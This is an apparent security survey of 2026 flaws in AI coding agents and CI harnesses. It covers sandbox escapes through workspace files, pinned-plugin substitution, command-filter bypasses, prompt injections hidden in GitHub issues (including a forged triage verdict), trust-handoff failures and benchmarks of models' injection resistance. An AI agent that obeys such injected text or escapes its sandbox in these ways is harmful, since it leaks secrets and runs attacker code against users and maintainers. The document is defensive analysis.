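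A vendor has to put the boundary somewhere, and a programmer who trusts a project will often run its build scripts anyway. Adversa accepts Anthropic's right to put it at the dialog. But consent is a weak defence when the dialog doesn't show what the user is consenting to, and Anthropic hasn't consistently relied on the dialog alone. If a project's settings would turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to exiting. Anthropic told Adversa that this warning is an extra layer of defence on a different surface, so its absence elsewhere doesn't mean a boundary is missing.

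Adversa counts three earlier patches for project settings that had too much power. The first dealt with servers that started before the dialog, the second with a setting that redirected the agent's API traffic to an attacker, and the third with a setting that skipped the dialog. Each patch covered only the reported setting. Adversa wants Claude Code to ignore all settings inside the project that approve servers, and to ask about each server with "no" as the default. Users can already get much of this protection through a managed settings file, which overrides any settings in a repository.

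### Runners that show no dialog

Nobody sees a trust dialog on a runner, so Anthropic's argument about consent doesn't apply there. Adversa reports that Claude Code Action turns on a project's MCP servers automatically, so a hostile branch needs only the `.mcp.json` file to start one. In Adversa's test, a server started this way sent the runner's environment, including a planted secret, to an outside address within seconds. Like Gemini CLI with its automatic folder trust, the harness proceeded as if it had permission when there was nobody to ask. Tenable's advisory TRA-2026-27 also concerns tool-server configuration in Claude Code Action.

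The action normally refuses to start for an account without write access, and GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary runs on forks. Adversa therefore overstates the danger from strangers when it writes that the attack works against every branch the workflow processes. The more likely victim is a maintainer who asks Claude to look at an outsider's pull request. That maintainer passes the action's permission check, but the outsider has chosen the servers if the workflow has checked out the outsider's branch.

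Adversa advises against running Claude Code headlessly on untrusted pull requests. For other pipelines, it suggests a check that fails when a pull request adds or changes `.mcp.json`. The check has to finish before the agent starts, because the server can copy the secrets in a moment.

### Files written inside the sandbox and run outside it

A hostile `.mcp.json` is visible in the repository before the agent starts, but an agent can also write a dangerous file later while obeying all of its sandbox's rules. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven cases that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity coding environment.

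| Product | What the agent could change or use | What acted outside the sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension, while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder not named `.git` | Cursor's git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the `.claude` folder | The program that runs hooks | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
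| Codex | A git command on the safe list | Git, through arguments and side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The connection to Docker | Docker's background service | Listed as fixed |
| Antigravity | A file of editor tasks | The editor, which ran the task later | Valid, but downgraded |
| Antigravity | System features that the sandbox had not blocked | The operating system | Valid, but downgraded |

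In most of these cases, the sandbox let the agent write only inside the workspace. That protected the user only if no program outside the sandbox would run what the agent wrote there. Development tools routinely run commands from workspace files, because projects have long used configuration files to specify how to build, test and start their code.

Cursor's sandbox protected `.git`, but git lets a repository keep its settings in a folder with another name. The agent could write a `core.fsmonitor` setting in such a folder, and Cursor's git extension then applied it. Pillar Security describes the mistake as "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". It recommends disabling that setting whenever an editor inspects a repository, and asking the user before trusting a repository that has newly appeared.

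Claude Code had a similar flaw on macOS. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607*, versions before 2.1.163 allowed a worktree to be named `.git`. A hostile repository could exploit this to run git's helper outside the sandbox and overwrite files in the user's home directory.

Docker is a program for running software in containers. Its background service often has more access to the machine than the agent does, so an agent that can send it requests can have it do things the sandbox forbids. Depi used a debugging interface in the same way to escape Codex's sandbox. The Docker case is also more likely to apply to build pipelines than the cases involving editor extensions, since pipeline runners often have Docker installed.

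Unlike GitSpawn, these attacks generally require hostile text to get the model to write the file or run the command. Google gave this as a reason for downgrading the two Antigravity reports, since the user would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection or be deceived in some other way. That is a fair point about how likely an attack is to succeed, but it is less relevant to the sandbox's value, because the sandbox exists for cases where someone has already manipulated the model.

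The vulnerability in a fourth Codex record from 1 September also depends on the model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes how Codex and PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, parsed the same marker differently. Codex therefore classed a git command that writes files as safe and ran it without requiring approval. If the command changed Codex's own configuration, Codex could start the attacker's MCP server the next time it loaded that configuration. The default sandbox on macOS and Linux could still stop the write, because the mistake bypassed only the approval step. OpenAI fixed the parser in 0.131.0.

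Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. Pillar sells a product that tracks such files, but its cases support this conclusion. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible, which would stop most of the escapes even if nobody had anticipated the file involved.

### A plugin pinned to a reviewed commit

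A plugin bundles commands, hooks, MCP servers and instructions that someone else wrote for an agent. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code's plugins run without a sandbox and with all the user's permissions. It also warned that updates had no version pinning or content hash, so reinstalling a plugin installed whatever was then on its default branch.

Pinning is meant to solve this. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history. A reviewer can read the plugin at one commit and record that commit's hash, and the agent should then install exactly that version, even if the plugin's owner later publishes something hostile or has their account stolen.

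In September, AIR Security disclosed a flaw named Plugin4Shell that bypassed this protection. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The owner of a plugin's repository could replace the pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

The plugin installer relied on the label "reviewed version". The agent's configuration named a commit that someone had approved, but the agents never verified that the files they obtained belonged to that commit. The reviewer's work was sound, and anyone who later inspected the configuration would have seen the correct commit identifier, even though nobody had reviewed the code the agents obtained.

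This failure differs from trusting a folder too readily, because these users had done what security guides recommend. A pipeline that installs a pinned plugin on every run could also receive the replacement automatically, on a machine that holds the project's secrets.

A small, effective fix would be for the harness to compare the full identifier of the commit it fetched with the pinned one, and refuse to load the plugin if they differ. The identifier depends on the contents, so the owner can't change a file and keep the same identifier without breaking the hash. This check would not cover anything the plugin downloads once it is running. Red Hat points out that a plugin's skill may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, and pinning the plugin's repository doesn't stop the code on that server from changing.

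## How common these flaws are: surveys of agents and attempts in public repositories

Manifold found the same git mistake in seven agents, and AIR Security found that four agents failed to verify pinned plugins, so the disclosed flaws are hardly isolated. How common they are is less clear. Some researchers have counted flaws in agents, and others have counted projects that expose an agent to strangers. A large count of actual attempts has also been available since November 2026.

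### Flaws in the agents

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents that run on a programmer's own machine. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered much of the rest. They found 15 security issues and combined them to run arbitrary commands through five of the agents and steal arbitrary data through four, in the default settings and without the user's approval.

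Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who either controls files in the workspace or plants text somewhere the agent will read it. All eight agents gave such an attacker at least one way to get text into the prompt. The researchers withheld the agents' names because vendors were still handling the reports, so readers can't tell which flaws vendors have since fixed or whether later surveys counted the same ones.

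Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, names the eleven popular open-source agents it covers. It examines what checks, if any, they apply to a command the model proposes before the shell runs it. Many harnesses search the command's text for dangerous patterns, but the shell changes that text before running it, for example by removing quotation marks, which creates a parser mismatch. Adversa AI tried five kinds of bypass, including running ordinary programs with options that make them destructive, similar to the git option Meged used against Claude Code.

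| Protection before the shell | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search over the raw text | Hermes Agent, opencode, goose | Bypasses worked in 16 of 16 cases for opencode and 22 of 23 for goose; Hermes Agent failed on all five kinds |
| Command split into words, then matched | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | Bypasses worked in 2 of 13 cases for Cline and 4 of 18 for Roo Code |
| The user's approval only | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once an automatic mode is on |
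| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host is safe until the operator switches to local mode |
| Several checks on the split command | Continue | None of 21 bypasses ran without approval in the editor |

Adversa AI counts ten of the eleven agents as exposed, but only the first three had a filter that failed almost completely. Three of the others had no filter, and two were safe as shipped. Continue's good result depends on someone answering its prompts. When Adversa AI ran Continue's command-line version in automatic mode, which a pipeline needs, 18 of 24 hostile commands ran or would have run.

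The complete attacks also worked only if the model complied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but deleted them when the request looked like a routine build step. In a test on Cline, the model detected the injection in one wording and followed it in another. *GuardFall* therefore shows that a successful wording exists, but not how often an attacker would find one.

Adversa AI's main pipeline example is weaker evidence against agents than it looks. In it, a contributor's pull request changes a build file so that running the tests deletes the runner's cloud credentials, and the agent runs the tests. But a pipeline without an agent would lose the same credentials if it ran the same tests. Adversa AI sells AI security services, so it has an interest in blaming the agent.

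According to OODA Loop, an earlier survey called IDEsaster found more than thirty flaws, and every tool it tested was vulnerable, including Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. At least 24 of the flaws received CVEs. The survey attributes the flaws largely to old editor features that became dangerous once an agent could write the files they act on. Because the flaws largely share this cause, they aren't thirty independent discoveries, but each product still needs its own fix.

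CVE counts can also be too low, since several of the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI never received a CVE. RyotaK's figure of about 50 reported bypasses of Claude Code's permission system is hard to compare with figures for other tools, because a heavily studied harness will get more reports than an equally weak one that nobody examines. All these surveys covered well-known tools, since those are the ones people use, but the results are weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller ones.

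Mindgard, which has also studied several AI coding tools, describes how Antigravity's agent failed to open a file of secrets with its file-reading tool and turned to the shell instead. Mindgard first recommends requiring a person to approve every terminal command, which it says blocks the largest group of direct attacks, but an automated pipeline has no one to give that approval.

### Projects that expose an agent to strangers

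A flaw in an agent matters to a pipeline only if an outsider's text can reach the agent there. Aikido's PromptPwnd research looked for projects where this was possible. The Decoder reports that Aikido found at least five Fortune 500 companies exposed to this risk, which doesn't mean that anyone had broken into them.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The researchers built a tool that traces text from an issue, pull request or comment into an agent's prompt, and from the agent's answer into later scripts. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. If the 496 are all in different workflows, about 3.7 per cent of the sample was exploitable.

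That percentage could be too low. The researchers found workflows by searching for references to reusable AI actions, so they missed any workflow that starts an agent with a plain command. Nearly 30 per cent of the actions they had gathered did not use a language model, so some of the workflows may not have contained an agent.

Wang and colleagues also use "exploitable" for a wide range of attacks, from those that make an agent apply a wrong label or post a comment to those that run shell commands. But they exclude sandbox escapes and bugs in the actions' own code, so their count would leave out most of the harness flaws disclosed in 2026. Those flaws could make a workflow dangerous even if its permissions appear modest.

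In some of the 496 cases, a script may treat the model's answer as trustworthy data. The researchers' example is OpenAI's issue labeller, which Depi later described attacking. A stranger's issue influenced Codex's answer, and a separate job with permission to edit issues turned that answer into labels.

Wang and colleagues also examined 1,033 of the reusable actions and found that 21, or 2 per cent, let a workflow's author control who may start the model. But some of the 1,033 don't use a language model. The researchers classed 160 as full agents, able to do things like edit files or run commands. Even if all 21 were in that group, about 87 per cent of the agents would lack this control. The study relied mainly on each action's published settings, so it could have missed an action that checks the caller in its code without offering a setting.

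The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown cases when contacting maintainers. They received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases. The unanswered reports could still be correct, since Cline had also been slow to act on Khan's correct reports.

### Attempts hidden in issues and pull requests

In June, Microsoft reported injection attempts in public repositories. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware counted such attempts. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. Their data included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, and a much less complete archive going back to August 2025.

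A search of public repositories found 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI agents. Only 43 of them, or about one per 3.3 million items searched, were attacks on somebody else's agent.

Automated counting would have greatly overstated the number of attacks, so a scanner's raw total should be treated with suspicion. After two models had screened the hidden text and the researchers had removed wording copied from project templates, 1,019 items were still labelled "attack". Reviewers confirmed 32 of them and found the other 11 attacks among items the models had given a milder label. In an earlier keyword trial, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing their defences against it.

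The average rate also understates the risk to prominent projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Another 11 came from one account that posted the same bait in its own repositories on a single day. Excluding those 11, about 59 per cent of the attacks targeted these six organisations. Gemini CLI's repository received four attacks between March and August.

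Some attackers had evidently studied their targets, because nine of the attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which an outsider would learn by reading the workflow. The most common goal was stealing secrets, with 19 attempts. Sixteen attempts tried to use the agent for some other job, and eight tried to forge its verdict. One of these eight, in Microsoft's `agent-framework` repository, posed as an internal note saying that somebody had already reviewed the issue. It told the triage classifier to return the values that a later gate checks before letting an issue through. If the classifier had obeyed, the gate would have worked as written but admitted the issue on a false label.

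Nakibly and Babo can't say how many of these people were criminals. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a test has worked, and several targets offer bug bounties. The accounts also weren't throwaways, as their median age was 2.8 years. But these services can receive real tokens, and the victim can't know what the recipient will do with them.

The researchers replayed the attacks offline against five models. The attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19 per cent of cases, and against none of the models once the researchers had removed HTML comments from the text. A project might well choose a small model for triage because it is cheap. But the test measured only whether the models followed the malicious instructions. A real harness might have blocked the resulting tool call, or let it run with more authority than the operator intended.

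The census's figure of 43 is best read as a minimum. The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed RyotaK's fake error message and the issue title aimed at Cline's triage agent before the unauthorised release. The archive also has large gaps. By August 2026 it held only about 2 per cent of the issues that the researchers' own search found, and that search didn't cover comments.

Two thirds of the hidden texts were messages between a project's own agents, such as claims on a task or notes about its state. The researchers hadn't expected projects to use HTML comments this way. These messages rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 per million in September. Forty-seven of the messages, across ten projects, recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check.

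Those 47 are trust labels in a place where strangers can often write too. An outsider could forge one by copying its format, and the forgery would work if the agent or script that reads it doesn't check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the code of these agents and scripts for that check, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real format. Still, this looks like an easy source of new handoff flaws.

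### Campaigns against ordinary workflow code

The best-known campaigns of 2026 against build pipelines provide less evidence about harnesses than their names suggest. In February, an account called `hackerbot-claw` began attacking GitHub workflows. Datadog found malicious issues and pull requests from the account in two of its own repositories, and describes the account as an AI agent built to target GitHub Actions and workflows that use language models. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, more cautiously calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

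AI was mostly a tool for these attacks rather than their target. Of the five techniques daily.dev lists, only one was prompt injection, and the others exploited mistakes that predate coding agents. A notice on the mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warned of workflows that ran code from strangers' forks with privileged credentials or put unchecked input into shell scripts. According to InfoQ (2026), a branch name was enough to attack a Microsoft project, and a file name worked against a Datadog project. Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours.

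Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. InfoQ reports that the attacker stole a personal access token, made the repository private and deleted 178 releases. Sources differ on how successful the campaign was overall. Cohen confirms code execution in three repositories, daily.dev gives at least five of seven targets, and Genkin (2026), in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, gives at least six. The figures may differ because each source required different evidence before counting a repository.

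Another 83 hidden commands, aimed at 61 repositories, also sounded like attacks on AI agents when they were reported in the autumn. The figures come from Nakibly and Babo's team at Radware, which discovered the campaign while studying prompt injection. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report on it in The Register. Someone posted the commands on 1 September from 74 GitHub accounts, many of them probably stolen, and 77 of the commands went up within 43 minutes. The targets included Homebrew, GitHub's documentation and, again, Trivy.

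These commands were hidden in HTML comments, like most injections aimed at agents, but they were meant for the shell. They relied on script injection, so they could run only where a workflow inserted outside text directly into a script. Radware found evidence that a command had run in two of the 83 attempts, but it could not establish whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. None of the attempts involved an agent's harness, so Nakibly and Babo rightly left payloads of this kind out of their count of attacks on agents.

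Conventional credential theft still happens on a much larger scale. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, describes a program that spread through stolen tokens and collected pipeline secrets and cloud credentials. It ran in a little over 1,800 repositories, although the headline gives the number hit as tens of thousands. An attacker could use a token taken from an agent's runner in a campaign like this as easily as one stolen any other way, and a later count of the victims might not show that an agent had leaked it.

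## What the cases have in common and where they differ

According to Witts, Meged advises security teams to list every label a product applies, such as "safe" or "pre-approved", and trace each one to see whether a later component uses it with more power. The table does this for the main cases disclosed in 2026. Its last column records whether the attacker had to get a model to act on hostile text.

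| Case | What an attacker could influence | Label | Who issued it | Who relied on it | Authority gained | Persuaded model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, git option | The value of a `git push` option | Harmless argument | The command checks | Git | Commands on the runner | Yes |
| Claude Code, two lists | The path of a file to print | Read-only command | The read-only list | The shell | Any file the harness's account can read | Yes |
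| Claude Code, WebFetch | The address of a page | Pre-approved host | The host list | WebFetch | A way to send data out | Yes |
| Claude Code Action, App name | The account that opens an issue | Trusted App | The write-access check | Agent mode | Starting the agent | No |
| Claude Code Action, edited issue | An issue's text | The maintainer's words | The write-access check | The prompt builder | Instructions with a maintainer's standing | Partly |
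| Claude Code Action, moved cutoff | A comment's apparent age | Written before approval | The search of the issue's history | The prompt builder | Content in a run with write access | No |
| Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, trimmed environments | Which file or process the agent reads | Secrets removed | The step that trims the shell's environment | The agent's file and shell tools | API keys and GitHub tokens | Yes |
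| Gemini CLI, folder trust | Settings and `.env` files | Trusted folder | Headless mode | The container launcher | Commands outside the sandbox | No |
| Gemini CLI, allowlist | A shell command | Approved call | Auto-approve mode | The shell | Any command on the runner | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, second workflow | The version of the code to test | Allowed to start workflows | GitHub | The test workflow | Write access to code | Yes, earlier |
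| Codex, duplicate search | `AGENTS.md` in a shared workspace | Well-formed answer | The script between the searches | The second search | The standing of project instructions | Yes |
| Codex, issue labeller | Requests to a debugging pipe | Confined process | The sandbox | CoreCLR | Tokens in the runner's memory | Yes |
| Cline, release cache | Files in a cache entry | Matching key | GitHub's cache lookup | The nightly release job | Publishing tokens | Yes, earlier |
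| Seven agents, GitSpawn | `.git/config` | Read-only git command | The harness | Git | Commands outside the sandbox | No |
| Four agents, project MCP servers | `.mcp.json` | Trusted folder | The user's click | The code that starts the servers | Programs with the user's privileges | No |
| Cursor and others, helper files | A file in the workspace | Within the sandbox's limits | The sandbox | Editor extensions and other host programs | Commands outside the sandbox | Usually |
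| Four agents, pinned plugins | The plugin's repository | Reviewed version | The reviewer | The plugin installer | Code with the user's privileges | No |

"Earlier" means that the attacker had to use the model to get onto the runner, but the handoff itself happened between ordinary jobs. The edited issue is marked "partly" because the harness presented the attacker's words as the maintainer's own. A model can refuse a request that would be harmful no matter who made it, but it can't tell from the prompt that the maintainer didn't make this one.

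The labels "read-only" and "trusted folder" each failed in two unrelated ways. In Claude Code's two lists, reading the file was itself harmful, while in GitSpawn the "read-only" command started another program. One folder was treated as trusted because a user had clicked to approve it, and another because no user was present to be asked.

Git, the shell and CoreCLR, all in the fifth column, are older than coding agents and cannot receive a harness's label, let alone check it. The harness's developers relied on the label instead. A security review of git would therefore find it working as documented, so a review of the harness would have to cover git's documented behavior too.

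### Seven classes of flaw

Sorted by what went wrong, the rows fall into seven classes.

- In a parser mismatch, the checker and the program that acts on a text read it differently (Claude Code's git option).
- With disagreeing lists, a limit holds only if two lists or settings match, and they don't (Claude Code's two lists, WebFetch, Gemini CLI's allowlist).
- With inferred identity, a component decides who is acting, or whose text it has, from a name or from an earlier moment (the App name, the edited issue, the moved cutoff).
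- With a hidden secret, the harness keeps a credential from one tool or process and leaves a copy where another can reach it (the trimmed environments, Codex's labeller).
- With files as configuration, a harness or a program it starts obeys settings from a repository as though the user had written them (folder trust, GitSpawn, MCP servers).
- With leftover state, a step that has little authority leaves something behind that a step with more authority uses (Codex's duplicate search, Cline's cache, the helper files).
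- With an unchecked identifier, a component accepts an identifier without comparing it with the thing it names (pinned plugins).

The second workflow in Gemini CLI's repository doesn't fit any of these classes. The triage job left no state for the test workflow to use. Instead, the triage job's token started the test workflow and determined which code it would run, which is a simple case of a confused deputy. Leftover state is the closest class, because authority moves in the same direction.

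Some rows belong in two classes. Cline's cache is both leftover state and an unchecked identifier, because the key named a dependency list and nothing compared the stored files with that list. WebFetch's host list conflicted with the operator's allowlist, and it also relied on a name to establish identity, since everything on Hugging Face was treated as the work of a reputable site. The choice of class affects where a maintainer looks. A maintainer who sees Cline's problem as leftover state will look at which jobs can write to the cache, while one who sees an unchecked identifier will look at what the release job verifies.

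Leftover state can also cause harm in the other direction, when a trusted step leaves something that a less trusted agent can then read. GitHub's checkout step saved its token on disk, and Google's login step saved a credentials file. Both cases belong with the hidden secrets, but a maintainer who checks only for ways a stranger could affect a release will miss them.

### Where the general pattern strains

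The idea of a trust handoff explains some rows much better than others. Gemini CLI's allowlist is a doubtful fit. In auto-approve mode the harness failed to apply a restriction, and saying that it labelled something "approved" is partly a reconstruction after the fact. The later case, in which the harness discarded an allowlist under an old setting name, fits even less well, because no component marked anything as safe and the operator's rule never took effect.

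Codex's labeller is doubtful for a different reason. The sandbox's rules evidently overlooked the debugging pipe; nobody decided that it was harmless. One could say that the sandbox labelled the process "confined", but that is true of every sandbox escape, so the definition does little to distinguish this case from the others.

For project MCP servers, the disagreement is about whether a flaw exists at all. The row belongs in the table only if the trust dialog's wording limits what the user agreed to, which Anthropic disputes. The wording does seem to limit what an interactive user agreed to, though this is a judgement about how people understand the dialog rather than about the code.

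The cases in the table were included because they looked like handoffs, so the table can't show what share of all harness flaws are handoffs. Some serious weaknesses don't fit the pattern. Adversa AI's survey found three agents with no command filter to mislead, and Claude Code Security Review had no check on a pull request's title.

### Prompt injection or an ordinary software flaw

Google's April advisory gave a single score of 10.0 to two flaws in Gemini CLI, and news coverage could lead readers to opposite conclusions about the role of prompt injection. SecurityWeek stressed that Meged's folder-trust attack involved no prompt injection. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* attaches the same score to Pillar Security's attack, which began with prompt injection and led through privilege escalation to a possible takeover of the whole repository.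 Witts attaches it to a mechanism the advisory does not cover, in which a child process could read its parent's secrets.

The statement about folder trust is correct, but it doesn't apply to the rest of Meged's work. The three Claude Code findings and the Codex finding all depended on the model following instructions in untrusted text. *Exploit Brief*, from the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, describes a proof-of-concept exploit that also relied on prompt injection. The exploit got Claude Code and Codex to run unauthorised code while they were looking for vulnerabilities, a task in which an agent should expect hostile material.

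The same bug can be described as both prompt injection and a sandbox escape. The Hacker News describes CVE-2026-26268, a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5 with a severity of 8.1, as code execution through prompt injection, while Cursor's own alert in February called it a sandbox escape. The descriptions are compatible because prompt injection turns the attacker's text into a tool call, and the escape lets that call do more than the sandbox was supposed to allow.

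A more useful test is which repair would have been enough. For the six rows marked "no", only a change outside the model would have helped. For the ten marked "yes" or "usually", either a model that refused or a sound handoff would have stopped the attack as the researchers described it. Where an operator had given an agent dangerous tools with no check on them, as with the documentation bot that Microsoft described, only a better model or fewer tools would have helped.

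Some attacks don't fit even this division. In August, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an attack on Claude Code wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The classifier in auto mode, which reviews actions in place of a person, allowed the malware to start. Claude noticed the compromise, but the classifier blocked its command to stop the malware.

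The argument over names may persist because the name affects how vendors respond. If a report counts as prompt injection, a vendor can treat it as a known limit of language models. Google downgraded two sandbox escapes in Antigravity partly because they required a prior injection, and GitHub called Copilot's exposed credentials a known consequence of its design. If the same report counts as a software flaw, people expect a fix, a version number and perhaps a CVE. Treating the ten combined rows as software flaws is more useful, because a vendor can test whether a handoff is sound but can only estimate how often a model will refuse.

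### How well current models resist

Those estimates have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79 per cent of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the older rate, and about a 19 per cent chance at the newer one.

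OpenAI and Anthropic also report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking models. The benchmark reuses about 1,800 attacks from those contests. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports 1.0 per cent overall and 0.3 per cent in the coding scenarios. Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against injection, while OpenAI's ran with safeguards on, so the comparison, if anything, understates Anthropic's lead.

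However, results on a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's resistance, as Anthropic warns in the same document. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 tries, under a headline suggesting that the model might have solved injection in browsers. By September, the model's figure was 4.8 per cent. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably accounts for most of the rise, though Anthropic had also changed the test conditions.

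Anthropic therefore also used an attacker that learns, a program that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios and then gave 200 tries at each. The table compares its success with results on the fixed benchmark, for models using extended thinking. The "probes" are an added safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Fixed benchmark, success within 15 tries | Trained attacker, success per try | Trained attacker, per try with probes | Scenarios beaten at least once with probes |
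|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

The successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 56.87 per cent all came from answers by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier passes requests to that model when it suspects misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, and it did so for about 64 per cent of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks worked. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.1 per cent, although the classifier may have left Fable 5.1 with the milder attacks.

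For an operator, this looks like another handoff. Someone who picks Fable 5.1 for a triage job because of its published resistance is relying on that model's results, but a different model handled most of the requests in this test.

Anthropic calls the trained attacker "highly permissive" and says that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk being detected if they try repeatedly. Both points are weaker for a public repository, because its workflow file shows the prompt and the tools, and attacks can be rehearsed in a copy, where failures needn't alert the target. Khan and Lisichkin each rehearsed this way. But few attackers have a tool comparable to Gray Swan's. The attempts that Nakibly and Babo collected from real repositories were much cruder and mostly failed when replayed. The true risk to a well-known project presumably lies somewhere in the very wide range between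 the two sets of figures.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. By November Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews.

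### What a perfectly resistant model would leave open

If a model never followed a hostile instruction, the attacks in the ten rows that depend on persuading it would no longer work as described, but the six marked "no" would be unaffected.

Five of the six cases require the attacker to do more than open an issue. Depending on the case, the attacker needs a pull request that the workflow checks out, a folder delivered with its `.git` directory, a project that the user agrees to trust, a plugin repository, or a collaborator's right to add labels. In the sixth case, the App name, a stranger needed only a single issue, but exploiting it only started an agent. If that agent couldn't be misled, the attack would have done little more than add to the project's API costs.

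A model that never followed injected instructions would therefore be almost enough to protect a job that only reads issues. It would protect a job that reviews outsiders' pull requests much less, because the harness may act on a branch's files before the model produces any output. Programmers who open unfamiliar folders or install plugins face a similar risk.

Even the job that only reads issues would still have one weakness, because strangers supply it with facts, such as the value that Claude copied in CodeAnt AI's test, as well as instructions. A model that resists every injection can still give a false bug report a high-priority label. If a later job treats that label as a maintainer's decision, the stranger has influenced that job.

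## Which fixes remove the flaw and which move it

Several of these attacks would work even if the model never followed a hostile instruction, so stopping them depends largely on what vendors and maintainers change in the harness and the pipeline. The table ranks the main kinds of fix from weakest to strongest.

| What the fix changes | Example | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden input | The ban on `ps` in Claude Code Security Review | Another program that shows the same information |
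| The form an input may take | Anthropic's wrapper for `gh`, which accepts only digits | A workflow that calls `gh` without the wrapper |
| What the agent's credentials can do | A workflow token that can only edit issues | Another job that trusts the text of an issue |
| Which job acts on the agent's answer | Separate jobs for Codex's two searches | A harmful answer that the next job accepts |
| Whether the agent has the tool or secret at all | OpenAI's labeller without command tools | An issue that earns the wrong label |

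The ranking is rough because how well each fix works depends heavily on the project. A token that can only edit issues protects a repository well if nothing else there relies on issues, but poorly if a maintainer's agent reads them.

### Blocking one command, file or host

A vendor can write a narrow patch in days. Such a patch seldom breaks anyone's workflow, and it immediately stops copies of a published attack. Anthropic took six days to make Claude Code's Read tool refuse to open certain system files. According to Microsoft, the refusal is unconditional, so it holds even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

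Attackers then look for whatever the patch didn't cover. Meged got secrets out of Claude Code in a new way after each of Anthropic's first two patches. Claude Code's startup git commands and Gemini CLI's allowlist also needed fixing more than once.

In the pipeline cases, the patched agents still read untrusted text on a machine that held secrets. Each patch closed one path from the text to the secrets, and an attacker could use any path that remained. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the same pattern in many AI products, whose vendors usually responded to a leak by closing the channel through which the data had left. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch 95 per cent of injections, since "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". A fixed rule that blocks a file is more reliable than such a product, but only for that file.

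Allowlists are harder to get around, but Lisichkin warns that their protection depends on what they allow. Even after Google's fix, a workflow that permits `cat` lets a manipulated agent print a token that an earlier step left on disk.

### Removing authority

A fix that removes a component's authority doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. For example, a stranger can still mislead OpenAI's labeller, but the labeller has no tool for running the stranger's commands.

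Secrets are harder to remove than tools because copies turn up in places nobody listed. Lisichkin's rule is that secrets must be "architecturally unreachable, not just absent from the agent's env". In practice, a separate program or machine has to hold the secret and make the privileged request for the agent, as Anthropic's proxy does in its cloud sessions.

When a key has to stay on the runner, Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and environment, giving each key only the permissions it needs, and setting alerts for unfamiliar network addresses or unusual traffic. These measures make a stolen key less useful and help someone notice the theft sooner, but they don't prevent it.

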